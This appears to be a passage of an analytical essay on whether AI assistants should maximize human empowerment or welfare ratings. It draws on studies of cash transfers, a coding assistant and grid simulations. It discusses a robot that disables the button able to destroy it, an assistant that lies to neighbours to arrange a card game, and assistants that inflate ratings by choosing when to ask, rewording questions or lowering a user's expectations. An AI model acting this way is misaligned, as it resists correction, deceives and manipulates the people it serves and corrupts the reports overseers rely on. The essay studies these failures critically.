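The woman who asks her assistant not to buy sherry wants one fewer option. A score with a long horizon may also favor not buying it, because heavy drinking would reduce her other abilities later. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to give her the means of self-harm only if it believes she most probably won't use them to harm herself. But if a nightly glass did no lasting damage and she simply disliked being someone who drinks alone, the score would give the assistant no reason to honor her request.

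Most commitments don't protect any later power. One of Cannell's critics mentioned environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The woman might give up her flat to live with her sister for good, knowing that she could never afford another. She would lose dozens of options but get the one arrangement she wants. A person who marries, or promises to be somewhere every Thursday, also gives up options for something they want, on a smaller scale. An assistant that scores a person's means would argue against every such commitment.

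The hardest cases concern the end of life. Cannell's essay notes that someone about to die has almost no empowerment, so an assistant that maximized it would favour any treatment that kept her alive and able to act, even if she wanted no more time in hospitals. A commenter asked what the system would do if a person decided to stop living after five hundred full years. Cannell answered that a system working only for her empowerment would never favour her giving up, although by then she might be powerful enough that its preference no longer mattered. The commenter replied that if people have to overpower a system to get something they might validly want, its designers have already failed.

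Cannell later argued that the score gives the right result in this case. He wrote that suicidal thinking comes from suffering, and that nearly everyone who experiences it would rather lose the suffering than their life. In his example, a cosmic ray damages a happy man's brain and makes him suicidal. Most people would agree that a good assistant should protect him. The argument works because a cure is available. It is much weaker for a dying woman whose doctors can only prolong her last weeks, and a score that counts what she could still do cannot distinguish between the two cases.

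A system might also stop people from permanently giving up its help. In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, a person has y bits of power with a robot's help and x bits without it. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives her one more choice, which adds a bit of power. But the robot expects her to press each button with some probability, and if she destroyed it, she would lose its help permanently. For most values of x, y and these probabilities, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless she seems too likely to press one of the buttons or its help adds too much to her power. In a simulation with y = 100 and x = 90, it allowed pausing but not destruction if the chance that she would pause it at each opportunity was below about 1 in 11.

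That figure is probably too optimistic, because the appendix doesn't use the paper's own objective. For one person, the objective gives a moment with I bits of power a penalty of 2^(−ξηI), where ξ and η set the aversion to inequality between people and over time. The appendix uses I^(−ξη), which falls much more slowly as I grows. With ξη = 1 and the same values of x and y, the robot keeps the pause button under the exponential penalty only if the chance is below about 1 in 1,000, and this threshold falls as the robot becomes more useful.

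Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot does it only when it preserves human power. They also suggest making the robot assume that at each step it might break down or turn against the people it serves. That would presumably make a working destroy button more valuable, but they don't prove that the robot would leave it enabled.

### An assistant that gains more than she does

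An assistant that increases the woman's power may increase its own power faster. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person what it finds. If the person cannot understand some of the findings, only the robot can use them directly. Similarly, the woman comes to rely on her assistant as it learns her passwords, her doctor's habits and the quickest way through the bank's telephone menu.

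Goal-attainment power does not reflect this dependence, because it is calculated on the assumption that the assistant will behave as planned. Suppose she could do 60 activities before the assistant came and can now do 140 with it, but only 40 without it, because she has lost the habit of doing most of them alone. If she could choose any of them with certainty, her power has risen from 5.9 to 7.1 bits, but without the assistant it would fall to 5.3, below where it started. The company could then triple its fee and she would probably pay, so the gain in her means could leave her with less money and no more pleasure than before.

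Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system that predicts it will occasionally break down would have an incentive to keep people from relying on it too much. They also consider it debatable whether a robot gaining power is a problem, as long as human power grows too.

An observer would find it hard to tell when the assistant had started to work for itself. Cannell accepts that even a fully altruistic system would begin by gathering power, because it would need power to help anyone. Its early plans would look much like those of a selfish system, which he calls probably bad news for people judging a system by its words and deeds. He hopes that simulated environments and tools for inspecting a system's workings would reveal the difference sooner.

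An assistant that controls what people know can also raise their power by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham note that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. Suppose a woman wants to play cards with three neighbours, and each would come if they expected the other two. The assistant could tell each neighbour that the others had promised to come, and the game would take place. The woman might be glad of it, or she might mind very much when she found out. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system's model predicts.

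### Errors in the score itself

In all these cases the woman's means really grow, at least while the assistant is working. But her score can also rise when her means don't. If channel capacity measures her control over what she observes, a mirror or an echo can inflate it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, 2026) still defines empowerment this way, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the reason that an agent needs to sense its influence on the world as well as have it. But suppose the assistant installs an app that repeats whatever word she says. If she can choose among 1,000 words, she has about 10 bits of control over what she hears next, while free choice among all 140 activities would give her only 7.1 bits.

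One commenter on Cannell's essay described how a system could get around the usual remedy of measuring control over states. The system could sit a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever she types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would then determine everything, but she would not know how to bring about anything she wanted.

In a household version, a keypad that scrambles her typing might set the heating, the lights, the blinds and the radio. If each has 16 settings, there are 65,536 combinations, each produced by a different code, and her channel capacity is 16 bits. Goal-attainment power handles this case much better. If she can only guess, she achieves any given combination with probability 1/65,536, and with ζ = 2 her power in this single choice is −16 bits. A score based on what she can do on purpose would lead the assistant to remove the keypad.

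That protection depends on how accurate the model is. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent approximates empowerment using its model of the world, so a poor model will skew the result. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu shows how much a "convenient" error about human behaviour can matter. Suppose the woman's true β is 3 but the assistant believes it is 5. It will offer her about 147 options, expecting her to find the right one 50 per cent of the time, and will credit her with 5.2 bits. She will actually succeed 12 per cent of the time and have 1.1 bits, less than she would have had with four options.

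The company could make this error unintentionally. If it tries several models of her behaviour and keeps the one under which its assistant scores best, it will tend to keep one that overestimates her abilities. Heitzig and Potham's system limits the damage by maximizing softly, favouring high-scoring actions without always taking the highest. They choose this partly because some actions only seem empowering. An observer could also catch this particular mistake quite easily, because the assistant predicts that she will succeed on half her attempts, and a week of watching her use the menu would show that she succeeds on about one in eight.

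### Enjoyment for its own sake

Byrnes objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, and better models would not resolve this objection. Suppose a drug relieves the pain in the woman's hip but makes her drowsy, so she can do 130 activities instead of 140. Her score falls by about 0.1 bits. Pain lowers the score only if it stops her doing things. If she could do all 140 activities without the drug, the assistant would advise against it, however severe her pain.

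Byrnes raised the objection in a longer comment that separated three claims: that an advanced system would have a robust concept of empowerment, that training could make it want to maximize that concept for humanity, and that the result would be good. He doubted the first because he couldn't use his own concept to work out how someone might spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. On the second, he observed that a person who feels bad about someone else's helplessness can end the feeling by helping her, by not thinking about her, or by ceasing to care. Cannell replied that he was making neither claim. He wanted designers to build empowerment in as the system's basic objective, so it wouldn't have to learn the concept from examples.

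*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) continues the argument over the third claim and includes Cannell's replies. Byrnes argued that infants cannot work out which actions will empower them, so evolution must have given people simpler drives that approximate empowerment. A fear of heights, for example, keeps people from falling off cliffs, which would disempower them. He added that approximations tend to stop matching what they approximate in new environments, which he called Goodhart's law. Cannell disagreed about infants. He thinks their brains learn largely from signals about how much information and how many options an action brings, and that fun probably emerges from these signals.

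Whichever of them is right about infants, the score gives no weight to pain or enjoyment in themselves. Under Cannell's compromise, learned values would decide short-term matters such as the drug. He expects the conflict to fade for beings who can have any pleasure at any time for free, but the woman with the painful hip can't. To decide about the drug, her assistant would need to know how much she hurts, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

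## What have experiments shown about giving people more resources or options?

If the assistant asked the woman how much her hip hurt, it would learn something that a count of activities leaves out, but her answer could also be incomplete. Sen (1979) argued in *Equality of What?* that measures of goods and measures of happiness both miss part of what people need.

Sen's argument about goods was a reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged how well off people are by their "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls presumed that every rational person wants these, much as Cannell later held that nearly every long-term plan calls for the same kinds of power. Sen replied that a list of goods would work quite well if people were very alike, but that conversion factors, including even temperament and body size, vary too widely. He saw an element of "fetishism"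 in treating goods as an advantage in themselves.

Sen imagined a disabled man who has as much money as his neighbours and is just as happy, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition or low expectations. He still can't get about, and measuring his money or happiness would miss this. Sen therefore proposed looking at basic capabilities, such as being able to move about or feed oneself. He conceded that combining them into one index is a serious problem, and that the weights would depend on the society.

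Sen also worried about maximizing total happiness. If a disabled man gets less happiness from each extra pound than a "pleasure-wizard" does, maximizing the total means giving the disabled man less money, although he is already worse off. An assistant serving two flats and scored on the tenants' combined mood would have the same reason to neglect the flat where its help improved mood less.

Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities,…or Well-Being?*, argued that when there are several kinds of means, departing from what a means-based theory recommends can generally make everyone better off. Suppose the woman's assistant has £100 a month and gets one point for each film and one for each taxi ride. Films cost £5 and rides £10, so it maximizes its score by buying twenty films. If she would rather have ten rides, the films leave her worse off. She would agree to switch to the rides, which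 is why Kaplow thought his result should trouble people who care about autonomy or consent as well as those who care only about well-being. He concluded that the appeal of means-based theories is instrumental. On that view, a score for means is justified by the welfare it brings, which experiments can partly test.

### A thousand dollars a month for three years

People can exchange money for many other means, so cash trials are a good place to start. In a plan for the non-profit OpenResearch, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues described what they called the first large-scale randomized trial of a guaranteed income in the United States. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Income Affect Health?* that 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants came from urban,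 suburban and rural counties in Illinois and Texas, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs.

The recipients' means did grow. Vivalt, Rhodes and Bartik, who studied employment in the trial, found that recipients spent more, especially on non-durable goods and services. They also worked somewhat less, and their jobs were no better than the control group's. A companion paper, summarized by Miller in *New Research*, estimates that recipients spent 44 to 55 cents of each extra dollar on non-durables, 21 to 26 cents on more durable goods, and almost nothing on reducing their debts. Their credit scores rose, but the money may not have lastingly improved their financial position.

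The effects on how people felt were different after the first year. The table combines findings from Miller and Vivalt's papers and from OpenResearch's *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Health?*.

| Outcome | First year | Second and third years |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Large improvement | The improvement faded |
| Mental distress | Large improvement | No improvement |
| Food security | Large improvement | The improvement faded |
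| Subjective well-being | Higher than in the control group | Back to the control group's level |

By the second year, Miller and colleagues could rule out even very small improvements in mental health, so the trial's size doesn't explain the lack of a later effect. Recipients went to hospitals, dentists and specialists more often, but Miller and colleagues found no improvement in self-reported physical health or clinical biomarkers.

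The gains in well-being faded before the payments ended, so the end of the payments can't explain the fading. OpenResearch suggests that wider economic events may have contributed. A large government package of pandemic relief, passed soon after the trial began, may have strengthened the effect of the cash. Inflation then rose, reaching 5.4 per cent by September 2021, and an expanded tax credit for parents lapsed at the end of that year. But the control group lived through the same events, so these events explain the fading only if they changed how much difference an extra $950 a month made. A year of inflation at 5.4 per cent reduces the buying power of $1,000 by only about $50.

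OpenResearch's other explanation is that a year of relief made people more aware of the stress and food insecurity that remained. If so, some of the benefit may have lasted even though their answers changed. The trial measured stress, distress and subjective well-being by self-report, so it tests a means-based proxy using welfare signals that are themselves flawed. Recipients also knew they were getting the larger payment, which could have influenced their answers in the first year. The biomarkers avoid that problem, but they measure physical health and would miss a gain in peace of mind.

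Individual cases show some of the differences Sen described in how people convert resources into well-being. One recipient, Ivy, used the money to move into a sober living house and was still sober when the programme ended. Another, Jeremiah, had long-standing health problems that kept him from holding a steady job. The cash helped him make ends meet, but it didn't give him comprehensive health insurance or a job with paid sick leave. OpenResearch's executive summary describes similar limits to what cash can do about chronic illness, childcare and housing. It also reports that recipients had more agency to make decisions that suited their lives.

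Another American experiment found no improvement in well-being. In *How effective is more money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned 5,243 people in poverty to receive a single payment of $2,000 or $500, or nothing. For the median participant, $2,000 was two months of household income. Bank records showed that both payments raised spending, but surveys after one, six and fifteen weeks showed no evidence of better financial or psychological well-being, cognitive capacity or physical health. Experts and members of the public had predicted benefits, with money at stake. The best-fitting explanation the researchers tested involved people receiving some money but not enough.

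Neither result shows that the money did people no good, because that depends partly on what welfare is. Writing as one of the OpenResearch trial's researchers, Eva reports in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* that there was no lasting gain in life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular areas of life, or the balance of good and bad feelings. She adds that the transfers gave people more choice, that people prefer more cash to less, and that the team saw nobody turn the money down. She thinks this makes the result slightly easier for preference utilitarians to accept than for hedonists. But someone who expected only a tiny benefit would also accept free money.

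For a hedonist, the later years of the OpenResearch trial look like a mild conversion failure, because reported well-being returned to the control group's level but did not fall below it. Based on the earlier argument about menus, we would expect this when a person gains means and loses nothing.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Cash leaves the decisions to the recipient, but a software assistant has to judge how much to do for its user. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (ICML 2026), the paper on empowerment and language models mentioned earlier, proposes a rule for this called Empower. The researchers applied it to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. They wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

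They trained it without any ratings from users. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a dataset of 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution. The researchers cut each solution at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η,

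where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole continuation and η (eta) sets the threshold. The assistant learned to write that much and then stop. Despite the aim of empowering people, another language model, Gemma-3-27B, had written all the training solutions.

The connection with empowerment is that predictable actions carry little information. When the action is the programmer's next piece of text, A, and the outcome is the later text, S′, effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about A:

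I(A; S′) ≤ H(A).

If the next line of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant might as well type it for her. But text can be hard to predict without being important, such as the name of a variable, and the assistant has as much reason to stop there as at the choice of an algorithm.

In the first test, Gemma played the programmer on 554 problems. On average, Empower raised the rate of correct programs by 192 per cent over a baseline that learned from the same solutions without the stopping rule. Gemma had also written the training data, which may have made it unusually easy to assist. However, Empower also outperformed the baseline when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer.

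The human trial had 18 participants. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more in practice. If each had chosen by coin toss, 14 or more would have picked it about 1.5 per cent of the time, which matches the paper's p-value of 0.015. A two-sided test, which allows for a preference in either direction, would give about 0.03, which is still fairly good evidence for such a small trial. Eleven participants found its suggestions more relevant, but chance could easily explain that result.

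Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, so Empower's acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher. But Empower also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so the average participant accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's. Participants deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, 9.6 against 12.9, but its suggestions were only about half as long, so the share of accepted text that they deleted may have been no lower.

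So participants preferred the assistant that offered them less. This fits the earlier calculation that people who make mistakes do best with a menu of a certain size. But it doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer options, because the two assistants also differed in how long their suggestions were and when they stopped.

The researchers designed the method to increase people's means but judged it largely by how people felt about it. Enjoyment, perceived relevance, acceptance and deletions do not directly measure what a programmer can do. User preference also affected the design, because the researchers used a pilot study to choose both the competitor and the setting η = 4 for the main trial, after using η = 0.32 in the simulations. By the paper's formula, a continuation stops once its total probability falls below about 80 per cent at η = 0.32, or about 6 per cent at η = 4. If each token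 has a 90 per cent chance of being the expected one, the assistant would learn to write two tokens at the lower setting and 26 at the higher. The empowerment formula did not determine how much of the work the assistant should take over. A company that tried thousands of settings and kept the most enjoyable would be optimizing a welfare signal, even if it described the product as empowering.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

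If an assistant's score counts only one person's means, it isn't penalized for reducing other people's. For example, the woman's assistant might book the town's only wheelchair taxi every morning in case she wants to go out. That would give her more options but leave her neighbour unable to get to the clinic.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of conflict in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on 25-square grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander were route-finding programs that earned a point whenever they reached a goal, after which a new goal appeared. The researchers trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its total empowerment over a run was lower than with an assistant that acted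 at random.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximizing the user's empowerment | Assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
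| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The overall range of 27 to 96 per cent therefore covers two kinds of assistant. The range for those that maximized empowerment was 27 to 56 per cent. The difference between the two objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows of the table, but not in the last two.

Yang and colleagues think the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander as interference and so froze it. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The 27 per cent figure may also be lower because the comparison was with an assistant acting at random. Such an assistant would presumably freeze the bystander now and then, so it is easier to beat than an assistant that does nothing.

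In some layouts the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because freeing it wouldn't have helped the user. The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers built the grids. They started the user where boxes could trap it, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often a household assistant would harm the neighbours.

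The researchers also proved a condition under which harm must occur. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense m more times than the random assistant does, after discounting. If each such action harms the bystander by at least d, and all other differences between the assistants benefit the bystander by at most c, the bystander loses at least md − c. This follows almost directly from adding up the gains and losses. It is not a safety guarantee, which would need to limit how large the loss could be.

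An obvious remedy is to score both people. The researchers tried this in a separate, preliminary test, using 110 generated layouts in which the simulated people also had to collect a key. Maximizing only the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. The sum weighted both people equally, which was only one possible choice, and a sum of this kind requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do. The woman's assistant, for example, would have to know about her neighbour's clinic appointment, or at least that he sometimes needs a taxi.

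### How hard these systems searched

None of these studies applied strong optimization to real people's means. OpenResearch sent recipients the same amount every month, and nobody searched for a form of payment that would raise a score. The Empower study trained a system, but only 18 people used it, each for 15 minutes on a programming problem. Yang's assistants trained for 1.25 million steps in each layout, but they affected simple programs rather than real people.

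Cash may also be a favourable test for means-based proxies, because recipients could spend it on whatever mattered most to them. An assistant maximizing a count of options or an empowerment score would instead choose for them, and might buy something like the 64-colour lamp.

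## How can a welfare signal rise while welfare does not?

If the company had asked the woman about her days, it would soon have learned that the 64-colour lamp did not help her. Her evening rating would probably have fallen once the taxis to her sister's house stopped.

The case for welfare signals is that they bear on welfare itself. A rating can reveal pain that leaves a person's count of activities unchanged, or a loss that nobody thought to list. Ordinary answers also carry information about what people will do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) cites research in which people's satisfaction with things like their jobs and housing predicted whether they later left them, in a nearly straight-line relationship. People don't get used to everything, either. The blog Replication Index describes early claims of almost complete adaptation to disability as based on weak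 evidence, and says that better studies, which follow the same people over time, often find lasting declines in life satisfaction. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that 85 per cent of the OECD countries with a national well-being framework include life satisfaction in it.

But this evidence comes from surveys in which no system was optimized to raise each respondent's score. The woman's assistant talks to her all day and has the evening's questions in advance.

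### From her day to the stored number

Even if her care stays the same, the assistant can raise the rating at several points between what happens in her day and what is recorded in the company's database.

A welfare signal can rise without any gain in welfare when an assistant changes what a person notices as she rates her life. Replication Index notes that better housing often changes people's overall life satisfaction very little, perhaps because they pay little attention to housing when they judge their lives as a whole. An assistant that learned this and was trying to raise her rating would leave the damp in her bedroom untreated and put fresh flowers on the table before asking how satisfied she is.

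Her judgement also depends on what she compares her day with. The assistant might truthfully mention that a neighbour waited three hours for his carer. The best-known survey question of this kind, the Cantril ladder, invites such comparisons because it defines the top step as the best possible life for the person answering and the bottom step as the worst. If she hears only about people who are worse off, she will place her own life on a higher step.

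The assistant may also control when or whether it asks. Suppose her honest ratings for a week would be 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, which average 6. If the assistant decides that she is too tired to answer on the three worst evenings, the recorded average rises to 7.25, even though she answered honestly every time she was asked.

An assistant could also raise a well-being score by rewording the question. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked people what they had in mind when they answered common well-being questions. Their interpretations differed from what researchers assume, and small changes in wording altered them. The researchers wanted to make the questions clearer, but an assistant could use the same technique to find the wording that produces the highest score. For example, "How was today, considering your hip?" would probably get a higher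 score than "How was today?"

She may then give an answer that she knows is wrong. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, studied this without observing anyone's feelings. They asked people how happy they would feel after some event and how they would answer a survey question about their happiness after it. The difference, which Andreoni and colleagues call self-reported misreporting, was substantial for some kinds of event. People who expected to exaggerate also reported greater happiness at the time. The woman has more reason to exaggerate if she thinks a low number will hurt the assistant's feelings or lead the company to take it away.

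The last step is recording her answer. She rarely gives a number, so the assistant has to turn a remark like "oh, not so bad, the soup was lovely" into one. If it always rounds up, the score rises without any change in what she feels or says.

### Reports, ratings and sensors

Companies can choose between several kinds of welfare signal, which differ in how they can rise without welfare rising. In a self-report, a user describes her life or mood in general, while in a satisfaction rating she rates a service, in this case the assistant. Measured affect is an estimate of her mood from her face, voice or body, made without asking her.

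| What the assistant could influence | Self-report | Satisfaction rating | Measured affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she notices | Yes | Yes, especially what it has just done | Yes, if it changes how she feels |
| What she compares herself with | Yes | Yes, including other services | Only if it changes how she feels |
| When and whether anyone records it | Yes | Yes | Less, if the sensors are always on |
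| How she reads the scale | Yes | Yes | No, but software has to turn the signal into a score |
| Her wish to please | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly for the face and voice, hardly for the pulse |
| The stored record | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The satisfaction rating is probably the easiest to manipulate, because the woman gives it directly to the assistant she is rating. It also covers less of her life, so she could give the assistant a 10 for its kindness on the worst day of her year.

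Sensors don't depend on how she reads a scale, and she can't easily fake her pulse to be polite. But software has to interpret that pulse. A heart rate of 95 might come from an exciting game of cards, a flight of stairs or a fright, and someone has to decide which of these counts as happiness. If the software learned from people's own reports, it may have learned their errors too. A system that searches hard enough could also act on the body directly, for example by using a warm room and a mild sedative to give her a slow pulse and a relaxed face.

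### What a 7 means

Even if she answers honestly, the company still has to work out what her numbers mean. Suppose it tries two assistants for ten evenings each. With the first, she gives five 4s and five 9s, an average of 6.5. With the second, she gives ten 6s. The first assistant is better for her if every step on the scale represents the same change in how she feels. But perhaps a 4 means she spent the evening in pain, while a 6 and a 9 are both pleasant. If a 4 should count as a 2, and the 6s and 9s are accurate, the first assistant's average drops to 5.5 and the second, with an average of 6, is better for her.

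Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed that this problem is very general. Surveys record happiness in ordered categories, such as "very happy" and "not too happy". Ranking two groups' average happiness from such answers requires conditions so strong that data will probably never satisfy them, and data from nine prominent areas of happiness research did not. An earlier version of the paper gave the example of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. The conclusion about whether it made people happier depended on whether the researcher assumed that happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution.

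Relabelling the scale can reverse only some comparisons. If the first assistant had produced fewer answers at or below each number on the scale, it would win however she spaced the numbers. In the example, it produced more answers of 4 or below but fewer of 6 or below, so the result depends on the spacing.

Kaiser and Lepinteur's reply to Bond and Lang is that extreme spacing is possible but rare. They measure unevenness by

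C = SD(gaps) / largest possible SD(gaps),

where the gaps are the distances between neighbouring answers and SD is their standard deviation. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale. To find out how people space their answers, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line. The sliders started in random positions, which would have given a C of about 0.3 if nobody had moved them. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.17 after corrections for lack of effort.

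They then reran more than 1,600 regressions from 73 papers on well-being. Plausibly uneven spacing could reverse the direction of about 25 per cent of the results, compared with about 60 per cent if any spacing was allowed. Precise estimates were much harder to reverse. The relative sizes of effects were more fragile than their directions, and the estimated importance of unemployment compared with income varied substantially even when the spacing was plausible.

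By their formula, a C of only about 0.05 would be enough to erase the first assistant's lead if the unevenness were in the right place. The gap between 4 and 6 would only have to feel as wide as the gap between 6 and 9.

Relative sizes are fragile, which is a problem for anyone who wants to optimize a rating. The company may be fairly confident that taxis and visits from a chiropodist both help, but how an assistant should spend £50 depends on which helps more. The assistant will also tend to work where a rating point takes the least effort to gain. If a joke can raise her rating from 8 to 9 on a good day, but raising it from 3 to 4 on a bad day takes an afternoon, the assistant will concentrate on her good days, even if the afternoon would bring her far more relief.

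Ratings are also hard to compare between people. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 people calibration questions that should have the same objective answer for everyone, and found substantial differences in how they used the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few prominent numbers, and that people with less education and, to a lesser extent, lower income are more likely to do this. Suppose the woman's neighbour only ever says 0, 5 or 10. An assistant scored on the two tenants' average rating would gain nothing from a small improvement in his life unless he was about to switch from 5 to 10. In that case, very little work would raise his rating by five points and the average by 2.5.

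Lang, quoted in Medical Xpress (2019), prefers to follow indicators such as suicide, longevity and morbidity instead. An assistant could not inflate those figures through persuasion. But they are of little use for judging one woman's week, and a system that tried to maximize her lifespan would bring back the problem of the unwanted hospital treatment.

### A false report and a changed person

A person can also come to read the scale differently over time. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a forum post, describes someone who rates her life 8 out of 10 until an experience shows her that life could be far better than she had imagined. She now thinks of it as 8 out of 50. Her life hasn't got worse, but an ordinary survey still stops at 10, so her number will fall. The woman's assistant would have an incentive to shift her scale the other way. If it gradually let her forget what a good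 week used to be like, the top of her scale would come down and she would give the same week a higher number.

Her rating could then rise from 6 to 9 in several ways while her care stays the same. She might feel no better but say 9 to be kind, which would be a false report. She might feel no better but sincerely say 9 because the number now means something else to her, so her report is honest but on a different scale. Or she might have come to expect less and really be more content with what she has, in which case her report is accurate and she has changed.

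A change in how people use a satisfaction scale is very hard to distinguish from a change in the people themselves. Prati and Senik discuss this problem for the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average life satisfaction in many countries has stayed flat during decades of economic growth. One explanation is that people became harder to satisfy as they grew richer. Another is that they became more satisfied but also rated their satisfaction more strictly. Prati and Senik say that both explanations predict the same data and that no study has definitively separated them.

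Prati and Senik propose a correction that assumes strict grading and uses people's memories. Suppose the woman said 6 last year and says 6 now, but says 8 when asked now how satisfied she was last year. If she remembers correctly, last year was worth an 8 on the scale she uses today, so her satisfaction has fallen by two points even though her ratings did not change. Ukrainians reported about the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures showed a significant fall after the Russian invasion. Most of the respondents Prati and Senik asked also thought that what they meant by "0" and "10" had changed somewhat.

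The correction has to allow for systematic errors of memory. Prati found in separate work that happy people overestimate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people overestimate how much theirs have got worse. An assistant that cheered a user up just before she answered the question could therefore distort her account of last year as well as of today.

Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want less because less is available. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having. Sen had a closely related worry about people who cope with deprivation by lowering their expectations. Wanting less can be sensible, as when a widow stops hoping to dance again and takes up the piano. Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009.

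The polite 9 is a measurement failure under every theory of welfare. Whether the woman who has learned to be content with cold dinners is better off depends on the theory, as it did with the old films and flattery. A hedonist has to count real contentment as a gain, while an objective-list theorist need not. Desire theorists could disagree with each other, because she is getting what she now wants but might not want it if she knew how she came to want it. So testing the accuracy of her report cannot show the company whether the assistant has failed in her case.

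### Which of her standards should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. The usual model of a decision-making system contains states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores the results. The paper adds a "cognitive state", θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function.

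In the woman's case, θ can be either her present standards or a lowered set. Each week the assistant has time to improve her care or to persuade her to expect less, but not both. Persuasion takes one week, and its effect lasts. The table gives invented ratings for a week under each set of standards. Under the lowered standards, she sees extra help as a fuss, so she rates better care slightly below ordinary care.

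| What the assistant does that week | By her present standards | By the lowered standards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her care unchanged | 5 | 9 |
| Improves her care | 7 | 8 |
| Persuades her to expect less | 4 | 9 |

Let r(θ, t) be the rating that she would give to week t if she held the standards θ. Over H weeks, an assistant could maximize any of these totals:

- real-time reward, Σ r(θₜ, t), which uses the standards she holds in each week
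- final reward, Σ r(θ_H, t), which uses the standards she holds at the end
- initial reward, Σ r(θ₀, t), which uses the standards she held at the start.

Over ten weeks, better care earns 7 × 10 = 70 in real-time reward. Persuasion earns 4 in the first week and 9 in each of the next nine, for a total of 85. The assistant therefore persuades her and leaves her care unchanged. By her original standards, those ten weeks are worth only 4 + 9 × 5 = 49.

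The result depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two weeks, better care scores 14 and persuasion 13, but over three weeks persuasion scores 22 and better care 21. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases like this one, with two sets of standards and a permanent change. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will influence her once it plans far enough ahead. Short horizons can also be harmful, as in another of their examples, where a news service that considers only the next click chooses clickbait, although one that looked further ahead would predict that readers become disillusioned.

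Final reward favors persuasion even more, because the lowered standards then apply to the whole period, including the week of persuasion. The total is 90, and persuasion would score higher even over a single week. This is a problem for Anderson and colleagues' proposal to judge AI systems by delayed outcomes such as reduced regret. Waiting gives a bad decision time to show its effects, but the assistant can use that time to teach the woman to expect nothing better, in which case she will have few regrets.

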